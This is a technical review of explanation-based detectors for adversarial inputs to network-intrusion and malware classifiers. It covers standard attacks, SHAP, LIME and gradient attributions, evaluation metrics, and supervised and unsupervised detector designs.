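# Detecting adversarial attacks from model explanations, and testing such defences fairly

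## Adversarial inputs, feature attributions and why one might reveal the other

An explanation-based detector defends a machine-learning classifier against adversarial inputs, which somebody has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels them. The detector examines an explanation of each decision the classifier makes and raises an alarm when the explanation looks abnormal.

Intrusion detectors use classifiers to sort network traffic into harmless and hostile, and malware detectors use them to do the same for files. Both face opponents who gain from a wrong answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label, and a large literature of attacks and defences followed. Explanation methods were developed separately, to let people check what a model had based its decision on. Nadeem, Vos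 and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explanations in computer security, found that 58% of the studies they reviewed used explanations to help analysts and other users of a model make decisions. Explanations can also be used to detect attacks. Noppel and Wressnegger, in another survey with the short title *SoK*, describe the hopes for this use and warn that attackers can also forge explanations.

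### What an attacker changes

Write x for the input, a list of n numbers, f(x) for the class that the model assigns to it, and c for the true class. A change δ turns x into an adversarial input if

f(x + δ) ≠ c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The second condition is that the change must be small. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of three ways: L0 counts the features that changed, L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and L∞ is the largest change to any one feature. For an image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel's brightness by up to eight levels. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to predict a specific wrong class, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do.

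Four attacks recur in work on detectors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient, which is how fast the model's loss (its error) changes with each feature, and shifts every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with many smaller steps, and after each step pulls the result back inside the allowed region around x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that it reached a similar loss each time. They therefore treat it as a stand-in for any attack that relies on gradients alone.

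*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change to an input that changes the classifier's label. It replaces the classifier with a linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The changes it found were on average about five times smaller than those from FGSM. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents an attack that minimises ‖δ‖ + λ·h(x + δ), where δ is the change to the input x, and h is zero or below exactly when the model outputs the class the attacker wants. The attack searches for the smallest weight λ that succeeds, and a further setting lets the attacker require a confident misclassification. It succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks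 from 95% to 0.5%.

All four use gradients, so they suit a white-box attacker, who knows the model's structure and parameters. An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs can often create adversarial inputs using a substitute model, because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others that do the same task.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If each of n features moves by ε in the worst direction, and the weights have average size m, the total moves by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, ten features shift the total by 0.01 and 100,000 features shift it by 100. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason. When each pixel could move by a quarter of its range, one of their networks for reading handwritten digits misclassified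 89.4% of FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### What a security classifier receives

An intrusion detector commonly works on flows, each of which is the series of packets that two machines exchange over one connection. Software reduces each flow to a row of numbers, such as its duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, the average packet size, the gaps between packets, the port numbers and the counts of control flags. A classifier then uses this row to score how likely the flow is to be hostile.

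For malware, the row is usually longer. A detector that never runs the file can use its size, header fields, imported system functions, readable text, how often each byte value occurs, and how random each part looks (compressed or encrypted code looks very random). Other detectors run the file in an isolated machine and record what it does.

Flow records differ from images in three ways. A flow has only tens of features, so the εmn effect is smaller and the attacker probably needs larger changes to fewer features. The features also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change a flow's average packet size without changing its byte count or packet count. Finally, the limit ε loses its usual meaning. For images it stands for what a person would fail to notice, but no person looks at a flow record, and the attacker's real constraint is that the program or connection must keep working.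 Carlini and Wagner remark that an attacker who slightly modifies a malware file, so that it stays malware but the classifier calls it benign, has defeated the purpose of the classifier.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution explains one decision by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get positive numbers because they raised the prediction, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative number because it lowered it.

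There are many ways to arrive at such numbers. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods shared one form, a base value plus one number per feature, and asked which numbers meet three conditions. The base value and the attributions must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. Only one set of numbers meets all three, the Shapley values, which game theorists had devised for dividing a payoff among the members of a team:

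φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average score when it has only the features in S. The result is the average change in the score when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that estimate these values for machine-learning models. Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP commonly fills the gaps with values from a set of background data and averages the resulting scores. The choice of background data therefore affects the attributions. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of features, which means about a trillion subsets for 40 features, so practical versions approximate the values. Kernel SHAP fits a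 weighted regression to the model's outputs on a sample of subsets, and Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network.

LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the input, by dropping words from text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Like Kernel SHAP, LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

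Gradient maps, also known as saliency maps, require access to the model's internals but little computation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which requires a single backward pass through the network. A large value marks a pixel where a small change would change the score a lot. These maps tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser heatmap.

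Computing a gradient map is nearly the same calculation as running an FGSM attack, since both differentiate the model with respect to its input. Yet a gradient map may fail to reveal an attack, as a linear model shows. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the gradient map consists of the weights, whatever the input, so no attack can change it. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature j is wⱼ times the difference between xⱼ and its average, so it changes in proportion to any change the attacker makes to xⱼ. Real classifiers are not linear, and their gradient maps do vary with the input. Still, the model's sensitivity to a feature is different from that feature's contribution to the output, and an attack can change one much more than the other.

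### A worked example with two features

Suppose an intrusion detector scores flows from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.5. Feature A is the number of different ports the sender has tried in the last minute, and feature B is the average packet size. Someone scanning a network for weak points tries many ports with very small packets, and the detector scores the flow at 0.9. The attacker then pads the packets with junk so that their size looks ordinary.

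| Features known | Score before padding | Score after padding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Features A and B can be added in two orders, and each feature's attribution is the average of what it adds in each. Before the padding, A adds 0.4 if it comes first (0.5 − 0.1) and 0.6 if it comes second (0.9 − 0.3), so its attribution is 0.5. B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.3. The two attributions sum to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. After the padding, A adds 0.4 or 0.3, for an attribution of 0.35, and B adds −0.1 or −0.2, for an attribution of −0.15.

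The score is now 0.3, and the model classifies the flow as harmless. B's attribution has changed sign. A's attribution has also fallen, even though the attacker didn't change A, because A's contribution to the score depends on the value of B.

Whether the pair (0.35, −0.15) looks abnormal depends on the rest of the traffic. If flows that try many ports nearly always have small packets, a strongly positive A with a negative B is rare, and a detector could flag it. If the company's own monitoring software produces the same pair every night, the detector will flag that too. An unaltered flow with the same two values gets the same explanation, so the detector picks up rarity and works only to the extent that altered inputs have rarer explanations than unaltered ones.

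### The hypothesis and the reason for it

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), who built the first detector based on SHAP signatures, hypothesised in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* that adversarial inputs produce anomalous explanations. They based this on a theory of why adversarial inputs exist.

The theory comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. With the true class y coded as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. Useful features that are not robust predict well on ordinary data, but a small perturbation δ can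 reverse their agreement with the label. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, whether or not it is robust.

In one experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly all the images looked mislabelled. A new model trained on them still did well on the original, correctly labelled test images, so the small alterations must have carried real predictive signal.

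Fidel and colleagues apply this to detection. They argue that a small change to an input can reverse non-robust features but leaves robust ones mostly intact, because reversing those would take a large change. An adversarial picture of a car therefore keeps the robust features of a car and gains non-robust features of, say, a cat. The classifier's decision should then rely more on non-robust features than it does for an ordinary picture, and the attributions should show this. Because these features are patterns inside the model and seldom match a single pixel, Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer.

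Later work has weakened parts of the theory. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in four different ways on data containing only robust or only non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, non-robust features gave 0.307 of the full images' accuracy in the worst case, while robust features gave 0.791. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This matters little for a detector, since the classifiers it guards usually come from supervised training. A bigger problem is their finding that models trained on supposedly robust features were largely non-robust under stronger attacks. If an attacker can change those features too, the explanation will show less contrast.

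Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some adversarial inputs might have other causes, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many do in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial image that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it barely changed them, the attack had exploited a quirk of the original model. With an L∞ limit of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks shifted the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the normal difference between the two classes, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The theory therefore fits larger perturbations better than very small ones. Inputs that exploit quirks may have odd explanations too, but the argument from robust features gives no reason to expect it.

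All of this evidence comes from images, where the limit ε keeps attackers from changing the robust features. An attacker who pads a malware file can change it a great deal, as long as it still runs. A similar split may still appear, because the attacker must keep the features needed to do harm (such as the ports that a scan has to try) but can change the rest. This is only an analogy, and it needs to be tested on traffic and malware.

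### Measuring a detector

A detector usually scores how abnormal each input's explanation looks and flags the input if the score passes a threshold that the operator picks. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags. If it flags 950 of 1,000 adversarial inputs and 500 of 10,000 unaltered ones, the rates are 95% and 5%.

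A laxer threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the detector in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is also the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input as more abnormal than a randomly chosen unaltered one. But it includes thresholds that no operator would accept, so a detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a false positive rate of, say, 0.1%.

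These figures also depend on who made the adversarial inputs and what that person knew. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier and ignores the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the input with knowledge of the whole defence. For both, the end-to-end attack success is the share of attempts that the classifier gets wrong and the detector misses. If 80% of attempts fool the classifier and the detector flags 90% of those, 8% of all attempts succeed.

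The padded flow was an oblivious attack. Suppose the attacker now learns that a detector flags any flow with many ports and a negative attribution for packet size. Padding the packets a little less might give v(B) = 0.2 and v(A, B) = 0.45. The attributions become 0.325 and 0.025, both positive, and the score is still under 0.5. The attacker is constrained because the attributions must add up to the score minus the base value of 0.1, so getting the score below 0.5 requires reducing their sum from 0.8 to below 0.4. But harmless flows also have low sums, and the attacker can evade the detector with an explanation that resembles one of theirs.

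## Choosing which explanation to monitor

The designer of an explanation-based detector first has to decide what to attribute the classifier's decisions to, which explanation method to use, what baseline SHAP should measure contributions against, and how much computing time to allow per input. A detector can work even if its explanations are wrong, as long as ordinary inputs get similar explanations and adversarial inputs get explanations that differ from those. Most studies, however, judge explanation methods by how well they serve human analysts, who want the true reason for a decision.

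Speed also matters more for a detector than for an analyst. Analysts mostly want to know why the classifier raised an alarm. A successful evasion raises no alarm, so the detector has to explain the inputs that the classifier passed as harmless. On most networks, these are nearly all inputs.

### Input features or inner neurons

Fidel and colleagues use SHAP values for neurons in the second-to-last layer, which are often very quick to compute. In many networks, only one linear layer lies between those neurons and the class scores, so a neuron's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its background average, and no sampling is needed. The explanation of a given class score is then just the list of activations, shifted and rescaled, so a detector trained on the activations themselves would be an obvious alternative.

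Monitoring neuron attributions requires a neural network and access to its internals. Many malware classifiers are collections of decision trees, which have no neurons. Also, if the owner retrains a network from a different starting point, a given neuron will respond to something else, and the old detector becomes useless. Input features keep their meaning after retraining, and an analyst can read them. The main comparisons of explanation methods on security data measured attributions to input features, so much less is known about how neuron attributions behave on this data.

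### Reading the model or querying it

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six methods. Three of them read the network's internals. The first is the plain gradient map. Integrated Gradients (IG) starts from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

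rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer. The other three methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and LEMNA) only query the model. LEMNA was designed for security data and fits a weighted mix of several linear models, whereas LIME fits one.

The researchers applied these methods to four neural networks. Drebin+ classifies Android apps from thousands of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. Mimicus+ classifies PDF files from 135 features. DAMD reads the raw code of Android apps, up to about 520,000 instructions, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in short pieces of source code.

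They judged the explanations by six criteria. Descriptive accuracy measures how fast the score for the predicted class falls as the features with the highest attributions are removed. Sparsity measures how many features get attributions near zero. A method is complete if it gives a usable explanation for every possible input, stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same top features, and efficient if it doesn't delay an analyst's work. It is robust if an attacker cannot detach the explanation from the prediction.

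| Method | Reads internals | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 8 µs to 11 ms |
| IG | Yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 54 µs to 0.69 s |
| LRP | Yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 2 µs to 29 ms |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 28 ms to 0.74 s |
| Kernel SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 0.43 to 9.1 s |
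| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 2.6 s to 11.5 min |

The scores are averages over the four systems, and the times are for an ordinary server processor. The times for the three querying methods exclude creating and classifying the altered inputs, so the real gap is wider. Warnecke and colleagues relied on published attacks to assess robustness, and rated all six methods weak. They recommend IG and LRP, or LIME where the model's internals are inaccessible.

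Detection depends directly on the stability of explanations, and little on their accuracy or sparsity. Suppose the attribution of one feature varies across ordinary inputs with a standard deviation of 1, an attack shifts it by 3, and the threshold flags 1% of ordinary inputs. If the attributions are normally distributed, the detector catches 75% of attacks. If the explanation method also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviation grows to 1.41, and the detector catches only 42% of attacks at the same false positive rate. Averaging four runs per input would raise this to 64% but require four times as much computation.

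The stability scores may overstate the noise, because two runs can swap the tenth and eleventh features while the attributions as a whole barely change. But such swaps can't explain the result on DAMD, where two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same app shared under 1% of their top 50 features. This instability comes from Kernel SHAP's sampling, so it doesn't affect every version of SHAP. Deep SHAP and Tree SHAP (a version for decision trees) calculate attributions from the model's structure and give the same answer every time if the background data stay the same.

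Completeness also matters. The querying methods need some of their altered copies to change class. Few features make an Android app look malicious and many make it look benign, so random changes to a benign app rarely get it classified as malware. In Drebin+, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies change class, and SHAP returned all zeros for one benign app. A detector has to tell evasive malware apart from these benign apps. Blank explanations might still help it, since altered copies of malware that has only just crossed the boundary would often be classified as malware again, giving that malware a fuller explanation than a real benign app. None of these studies tested this.

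A defender who can only query the classifier can also train a copy on its outputs and explain the copy. Warnecke and colleagues did this with LRP. The copies' explanations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original's for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+.

### Retraining the classifier

Owners of malware classifiers retrain them as new malware appears, which may change the explanations. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, tested this on five collections of Android malware. They used LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, and Anchor and LORE, which explain decisions with if-then rules. Their main classifiers used 295 features and were random forests, in which many decision trees vote. They trained forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees on the same data and compared the top features each method gave for the same app. The overlap was around 0.85 for LIME and SHAP,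 below 0.6 for Anchor and LORE, and below 0.4 for LEMNA.

This looks like a harder test than running a method twice on one model, yet LIME and SHAP did far better than in Warnecke and colleagues' experiments. The number of features cannot fully explain the difference, because LIME scored just 0.446 on Mimicus+, which has only 135 features. The type of classifier probably matters too, because Fan and colleagues also found LIME and SHAP much less stable on a small neural network than on a support vector machine. Anyone building a detector should therefore measure stability on the classifier it will protect. Adding a tree to a forest is also a very mild change compared with retraining on a new year's malware.

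Fan and colleagues also checked whether explanations were more alike within a malware family than between families. On a collection of 36 families, the difference in overlap was 0.61 for LIME, 0.35 for SHAP and 0.14 for LEMNA. A detector needs a similar separation, but these families have different labels, whereas the detector must separate evasive malware from benign apps with the same label.

The five methods agreed poorly, with an average overlap below 0.3. For one app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against. A detector trained on one method's output cannot be used with another's.

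### Background data and running time

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that the SHAP values of a small linear model changed drastically when 100 random points between 0 and 10 replaced a background of zeros. In a linear model, changing the background shifts each feature's attribution by the same amount for every input. A detector would therefore lose nothing if it were trained and run with the new background, but if it were trained with the old one and run with the new one, the attributions of every ordinary input would be shifted from the values it was trained on. In a nonlinear model, the shift also varies from input to input.

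*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds gave more stable SHAP values and rankings, though it tested only one dataset and one model. It recommends using as much background data as is practical, up to the whole training set, and first doing a trial run with about 100 records to estimate the computation needed. A detector can avoid the variation between samples by reusing one stored background. Its size still matters, because a small sample may leave out rare but legitimate traffic, which could then get extreme attributions and set off false alarms.

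The builder can also restrict the background to harmless traffic. The attributions then add up to the input's score minus the average harmless score. This total is near zero for an ordinary harmless flow. An evasive flow also has a low total, but its attributions may include large positive and negative values that cancel out.

The number of classifier runs Kernel SHAP needs grows in proportion to the number of background records: 1,000 subsets of features and 100 background records mean 100,000 runs for one input. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods on intrusion detectors. For a neural network, an explanation took 92 ms with LIME, 65 ms with SHAP and 0.7 ms with IG, or about 11, 15 and 1,400 flows per second. For XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, SHAP took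 0.1 ms. The paper does not name the hardware, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute speeds. On Android malware, Fan and colleagues needed 0.5 to 1.6 seconds per app with LIME and up to 4.5 seconds with SHAP, while the rule-based methods took between 52 seconds and 3.6 minutes. These times might be acceptable for screening uploads to an app store, but not for live traffic.

### How far an attack moves the explanation

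*Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on traffic from Internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. Munilla and Khammas altered 100 flows from each of three datasets with DeepFool and counted how many of the top ten features stayed in the top ten. The chance column gives k/n, the average fractional overlap between two random sets of k = 10 features out of n.

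| Dataset | Features | Chance | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

LIME has the same average and confidence interval for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, so one set of figures may be a copying error. DeepFool seldom changed the predicted class on Edge-IIoT, so the high overlaps there are weak evidence about successful attacks.

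A detector needs an explanation that changes under attack, so the high overlap that Munilla and Khammas count as a strength is a weakness here, and SHAP looks better because its overlap is low. But the low overlaps could be noise. In three of Warnecke and colleagues' four systems, Kernel SHAP's top features overlapped by only 0.26 to 0.44 between runs on the same input, with no attack. Munilla and Khammas used Kernel SHAP for some models and report no repeat runs on unaltered flows.

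Even a real change in the explanation may not help detect an attack. When an attack modifies a hostile flow so that the classifier labels it harmless, the explanation changes partly because it now explains a different label. The detector has no access to the original flow, so a low overlap between the old and new explanations doesn't help if the new one looks like those of ordinary harmless flows.

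In another test, Munilla and Khammas added a meaningless feature to the data before training. After the attack, LIME ranked that feature at the top in their examples, while SHAP kept more of the original features. LIME's ranking would mislead an analyst, but a detector could use it if it occurred only under attack.

### Features that depend on one another

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) object that SHAP describes a game chosen by the analyst, which may not match what the malware does. The features are the players, and the rules depend on how the analyst fills in missing features. Interventional SHAP uses background values regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP uses values that fit them.

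The difference matters because the features of a program file depend on one another. Compressing a file changes its byte counts, its randomness and its readable text all at once. Interventional SHAP therefore asks the classifier to score combinations that no real file would have. Conditional SHAP avoids this but gives credit to features that the classifier ignores. If the score g(B) depends only on feature B, Mohseni and colleagues prove that an unused feature R still receives

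φ_R = ½ × (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

If the average score is 0.3 but files with this value of R average 0.7, R gets +0.2, even though changing R alone would never change the score. In a different collection, where such files average 0.1, R gets −0.1 with the same classifier.

Mohseni and colleagues also prove that if m features carry the same information, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally, so the one that the classifier uses gets only 1/m of it. They tested this by duplicating 20 features in EMBER-2018, a dataset of Windows program files. With the LightGBM classifier, the original features lost 49.5% of their attribution, against a predicted 50%. With XGBoost, the losses were erratic. The median loss was 28.9% in tests with up to 100 duplicates, but some groups of features lost more than 80%. The paper describes the classifiers as fixed, yet it explains the results by how each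 classifier's training algorithm selected among duplicates while building trees, which implies retraining. If so, the experiment shows the effect of retraining a classifier with redundant features, and is weaker evidence about SHAP on an unchanged model.

None of this rules out a SHAP-based detector. If the classifier, the method and the background stay fixed, the explanation is a fixed function of the input (apart from any sampling noise), and credit is misplaced in the same way for every file. The misplaced credit may even help detection. Suppose an attacker changes B to bring the score down to 0.1 and leaves R alone. Conditional SHAP gives R +0.2 and B −0.4, an odd pair for two features that normally agree. Interventional SHAP always gives R zero, so it would not reveal the mismatch. A detector that reads the raw features could also spot the mismatch, so a comparison with one is necessary.

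The objection matters when the owner updates the data behind conditional SHAP to include new software or a new malware family. The update can reverse the sign of an attribution even if the classifier stays the same, and the detector will then need retraining. Sharing credit between features also weakens any rule based on a single feature. An analyst who receives an alarm should not read the attributions as an account of what the file does.

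### Explanations that ignore protocol rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues make a related objection about network traffic. LIME and SHAP may query the classifier with impossible flows, such as one whose average packet is larger than its largest, or one that has TCP control flags but doesn't use TCP. The training data contains no such flows, so the classifier hasn't learned how to treat them. The researchers prove that if an explanation method queries only possible flows, two classifiers that respond identically to those flows get identical explanations. If the method also queries impossible flows, the explanations may differ.

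They built versions of the methods that respect protocol rules and tested them on four intrusion datasets with three types of classifier. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME had given the same top features on every run. With repaired queries, the average overlap in top features between runs fell to 0.575 in those six and rose from 0.31 to 0.58 in the other six. LIME's apparent reliability thus depended heavily on where it sampled. The new versions are also slower. LIME on the neural network took 1.7 seconds instead of 92 ms, and SHAP on XGBoost took 2 seconds instead of 0.1 ms.

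A detector can tolerate explanations that query the classifier on impossible inputs, as long as those queries affect the explanations the same way every time. Retraining is a danger here too, because a new version of the classifier may treat all real traffic exactly as the old one did and still get different explanations. The detector's false alarms could then jump while every test of the classifier looks normal.

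El-Mahmoud and colleagues also attacked the neural network with FGSM, repaired the altered flows so they obeyed the rules, and compared the explanations before and after. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of attributions point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
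| LIME | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Protocol-aware IG | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

SHAP and IG gave identical top features on repeated runs in this study, so random noise is unlikely to explain why their similarity fell under attack. The fall also grew with the size of the attack, as a usable signal should. LIME's explanations before and after even the smallest attack were almost unrelated, which looks more like noise because, on one dataset, its top features for this type of network overlapped by only 0.17 between runs. SHAP without random sampling and IG are therefore better candidates than LIME for guarding a neural network. Protocol-aware IG changed less under attack than standard IG. That helps an analyst but makes attacks harder to detect unless the explanations of ordinary flows also vary less, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure.

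## Building a detector from explanation patterns

The chosen explanation method produces a list of attributions for each input, and the detector needs a rule for deciding from that list whether to raise an alarm. A supervised detector learns this rule from explanations of both ordinary and adversarial inputs, while an unsupervised detector learns only from explanations of ordinary inputs and flags any that differ from them. Researchers developed most of the basic designs between 2019 and 2022 on images, text and medical data, and tested them only against oblivious attacks.

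### Training on ordinary and adversarial explanations

To build their SHAP detector, Fidel and colleagues first made a stock of adversarial images. A program randomly picked an ordinary image, an attack, a distance measure, the attack's settings and a wrong target class. It then ran the attack and kept the resulting image if the classifier assigned it to the target class. Fidel and colleagues then computed Deep SHAP values for the second-to-last layer, separately for each class. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each image has a signature of 640 numbers. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the layer has 128 neurons and the signature has 1,280 numbers. The detector is a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes the signature as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

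Because the signature covers all ten classes, it can show patterns from two classes at once. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. The car's signature kept two of the five distinctive rows found in ordinary cars and gained part of a pattern that ordinary cats share. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the surviving rows correspond to robust features of cars, but they call this speculation.

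The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 detector on 19,463 ordinary and 10,134 adversarial images. On new images it reached an AUC of 0.966, and the MNIST detector reached 0.967. To imitate unknown attacks, they left one type of attack out of the training data at a time and tested the detectors on that type. The AUCs barely changed, at 0.965 for CIFAR-10 and 0.973 for MNIST.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each test left out only one combination of attack and distance measure. When PGD with an L2 limit was left out, for example, the training data could still include PGD with an L∞ limit, or the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. The design works only if future attacks disturb the signature in roughly the same way as some attack already in the training data. Fidel and colleagues partly accept this, since they advise operators to keep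 adding newly discovered attacks. They also did not compare their detector with one trained on the neurons' activations, so it is unknown whether computing SHAP values improves detection.

In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) applied the design to text. They used an attack called PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms, choosing the replacements that most affect the classifier's output, until the label changes. A spell checker can't detect these changes. The classifier cuts or pads every text to 100 words, and Deep SHAP gives each word one attribution per class, so a film review labelled positive or negative gets 200 numbers. Huber and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on these numbers and measured F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct.

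| Dataset | Texts, half of them altered | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG_News (news topics) | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Yelp Polarity (reviews) | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

A detector that flags every text scores 0.67 when half the texts are altered. On AG_News, a support vector machine restricted to a weighted sum of the attributions also scored 0.67. The useful signal must therefore lie in combinations of attributions. This makes sense for text, because the seventh word of one article is unrelated to the seventh word of another.

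In Huber and colleagues' transfer test, a detector trained on Yelp reviews scored 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. They call this promising because the best earlier text detector had scored 0.77 and 0.63, but flagging every text would have done about as well as the Yelp detector. The detectors trained on IMDb and SST-2 did worse on each other's data, scoring 0.56 and 0.42. The earlier detector's scores come from its original paper, so the two methods were not tested on the same altered texts.

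The text detector needs little data, as its score on AG_News levelled off after 3,000 to 4,000 training examples. But all the adversarial examples used for training and testing came from PWWS, so the experiment does not show how the detector would handle other attacks. Huber and colleagues doubt that attributions for single words would reveal attacks that add negations or paraphrase whole sentences.

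A detector that relies on a classifier's neurons stops working when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026) therefore tries to transfer detectors from one network to another.

### Learning what ordinary explanations look like

The simplest unsupervised detector compares an explanation with the typical one for the predicted class. The builder records the average μ and standard deviation σ of each attribution over ordinary inputs, and scores a new explanation φ by

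d = Σ [ (φⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ ]²

Checking each attribution separately misses unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary. An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it, can detect these combinations. After training on ordinary explanations, it reconstructs similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector flags an input when the reconstruction error passes a threshold.

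In the port-scanning example, suppose that the attribution of packet size is usually about 0.6 times that of port count among flows the classifier passes as harmless. An autoencoder that compresses the two attributions into one number will learn this line and map every pair onto it. The padded scan had attributions of 0.35 for port count and −0.15 for packet size, which lie 0.31 from the line, so a detector with a threshold of 0.2 catches it. The attacker's second version, with less padding, had attributions of 0.325 and 0.025, which lie only 0.15 from the line, so the detector misses it.

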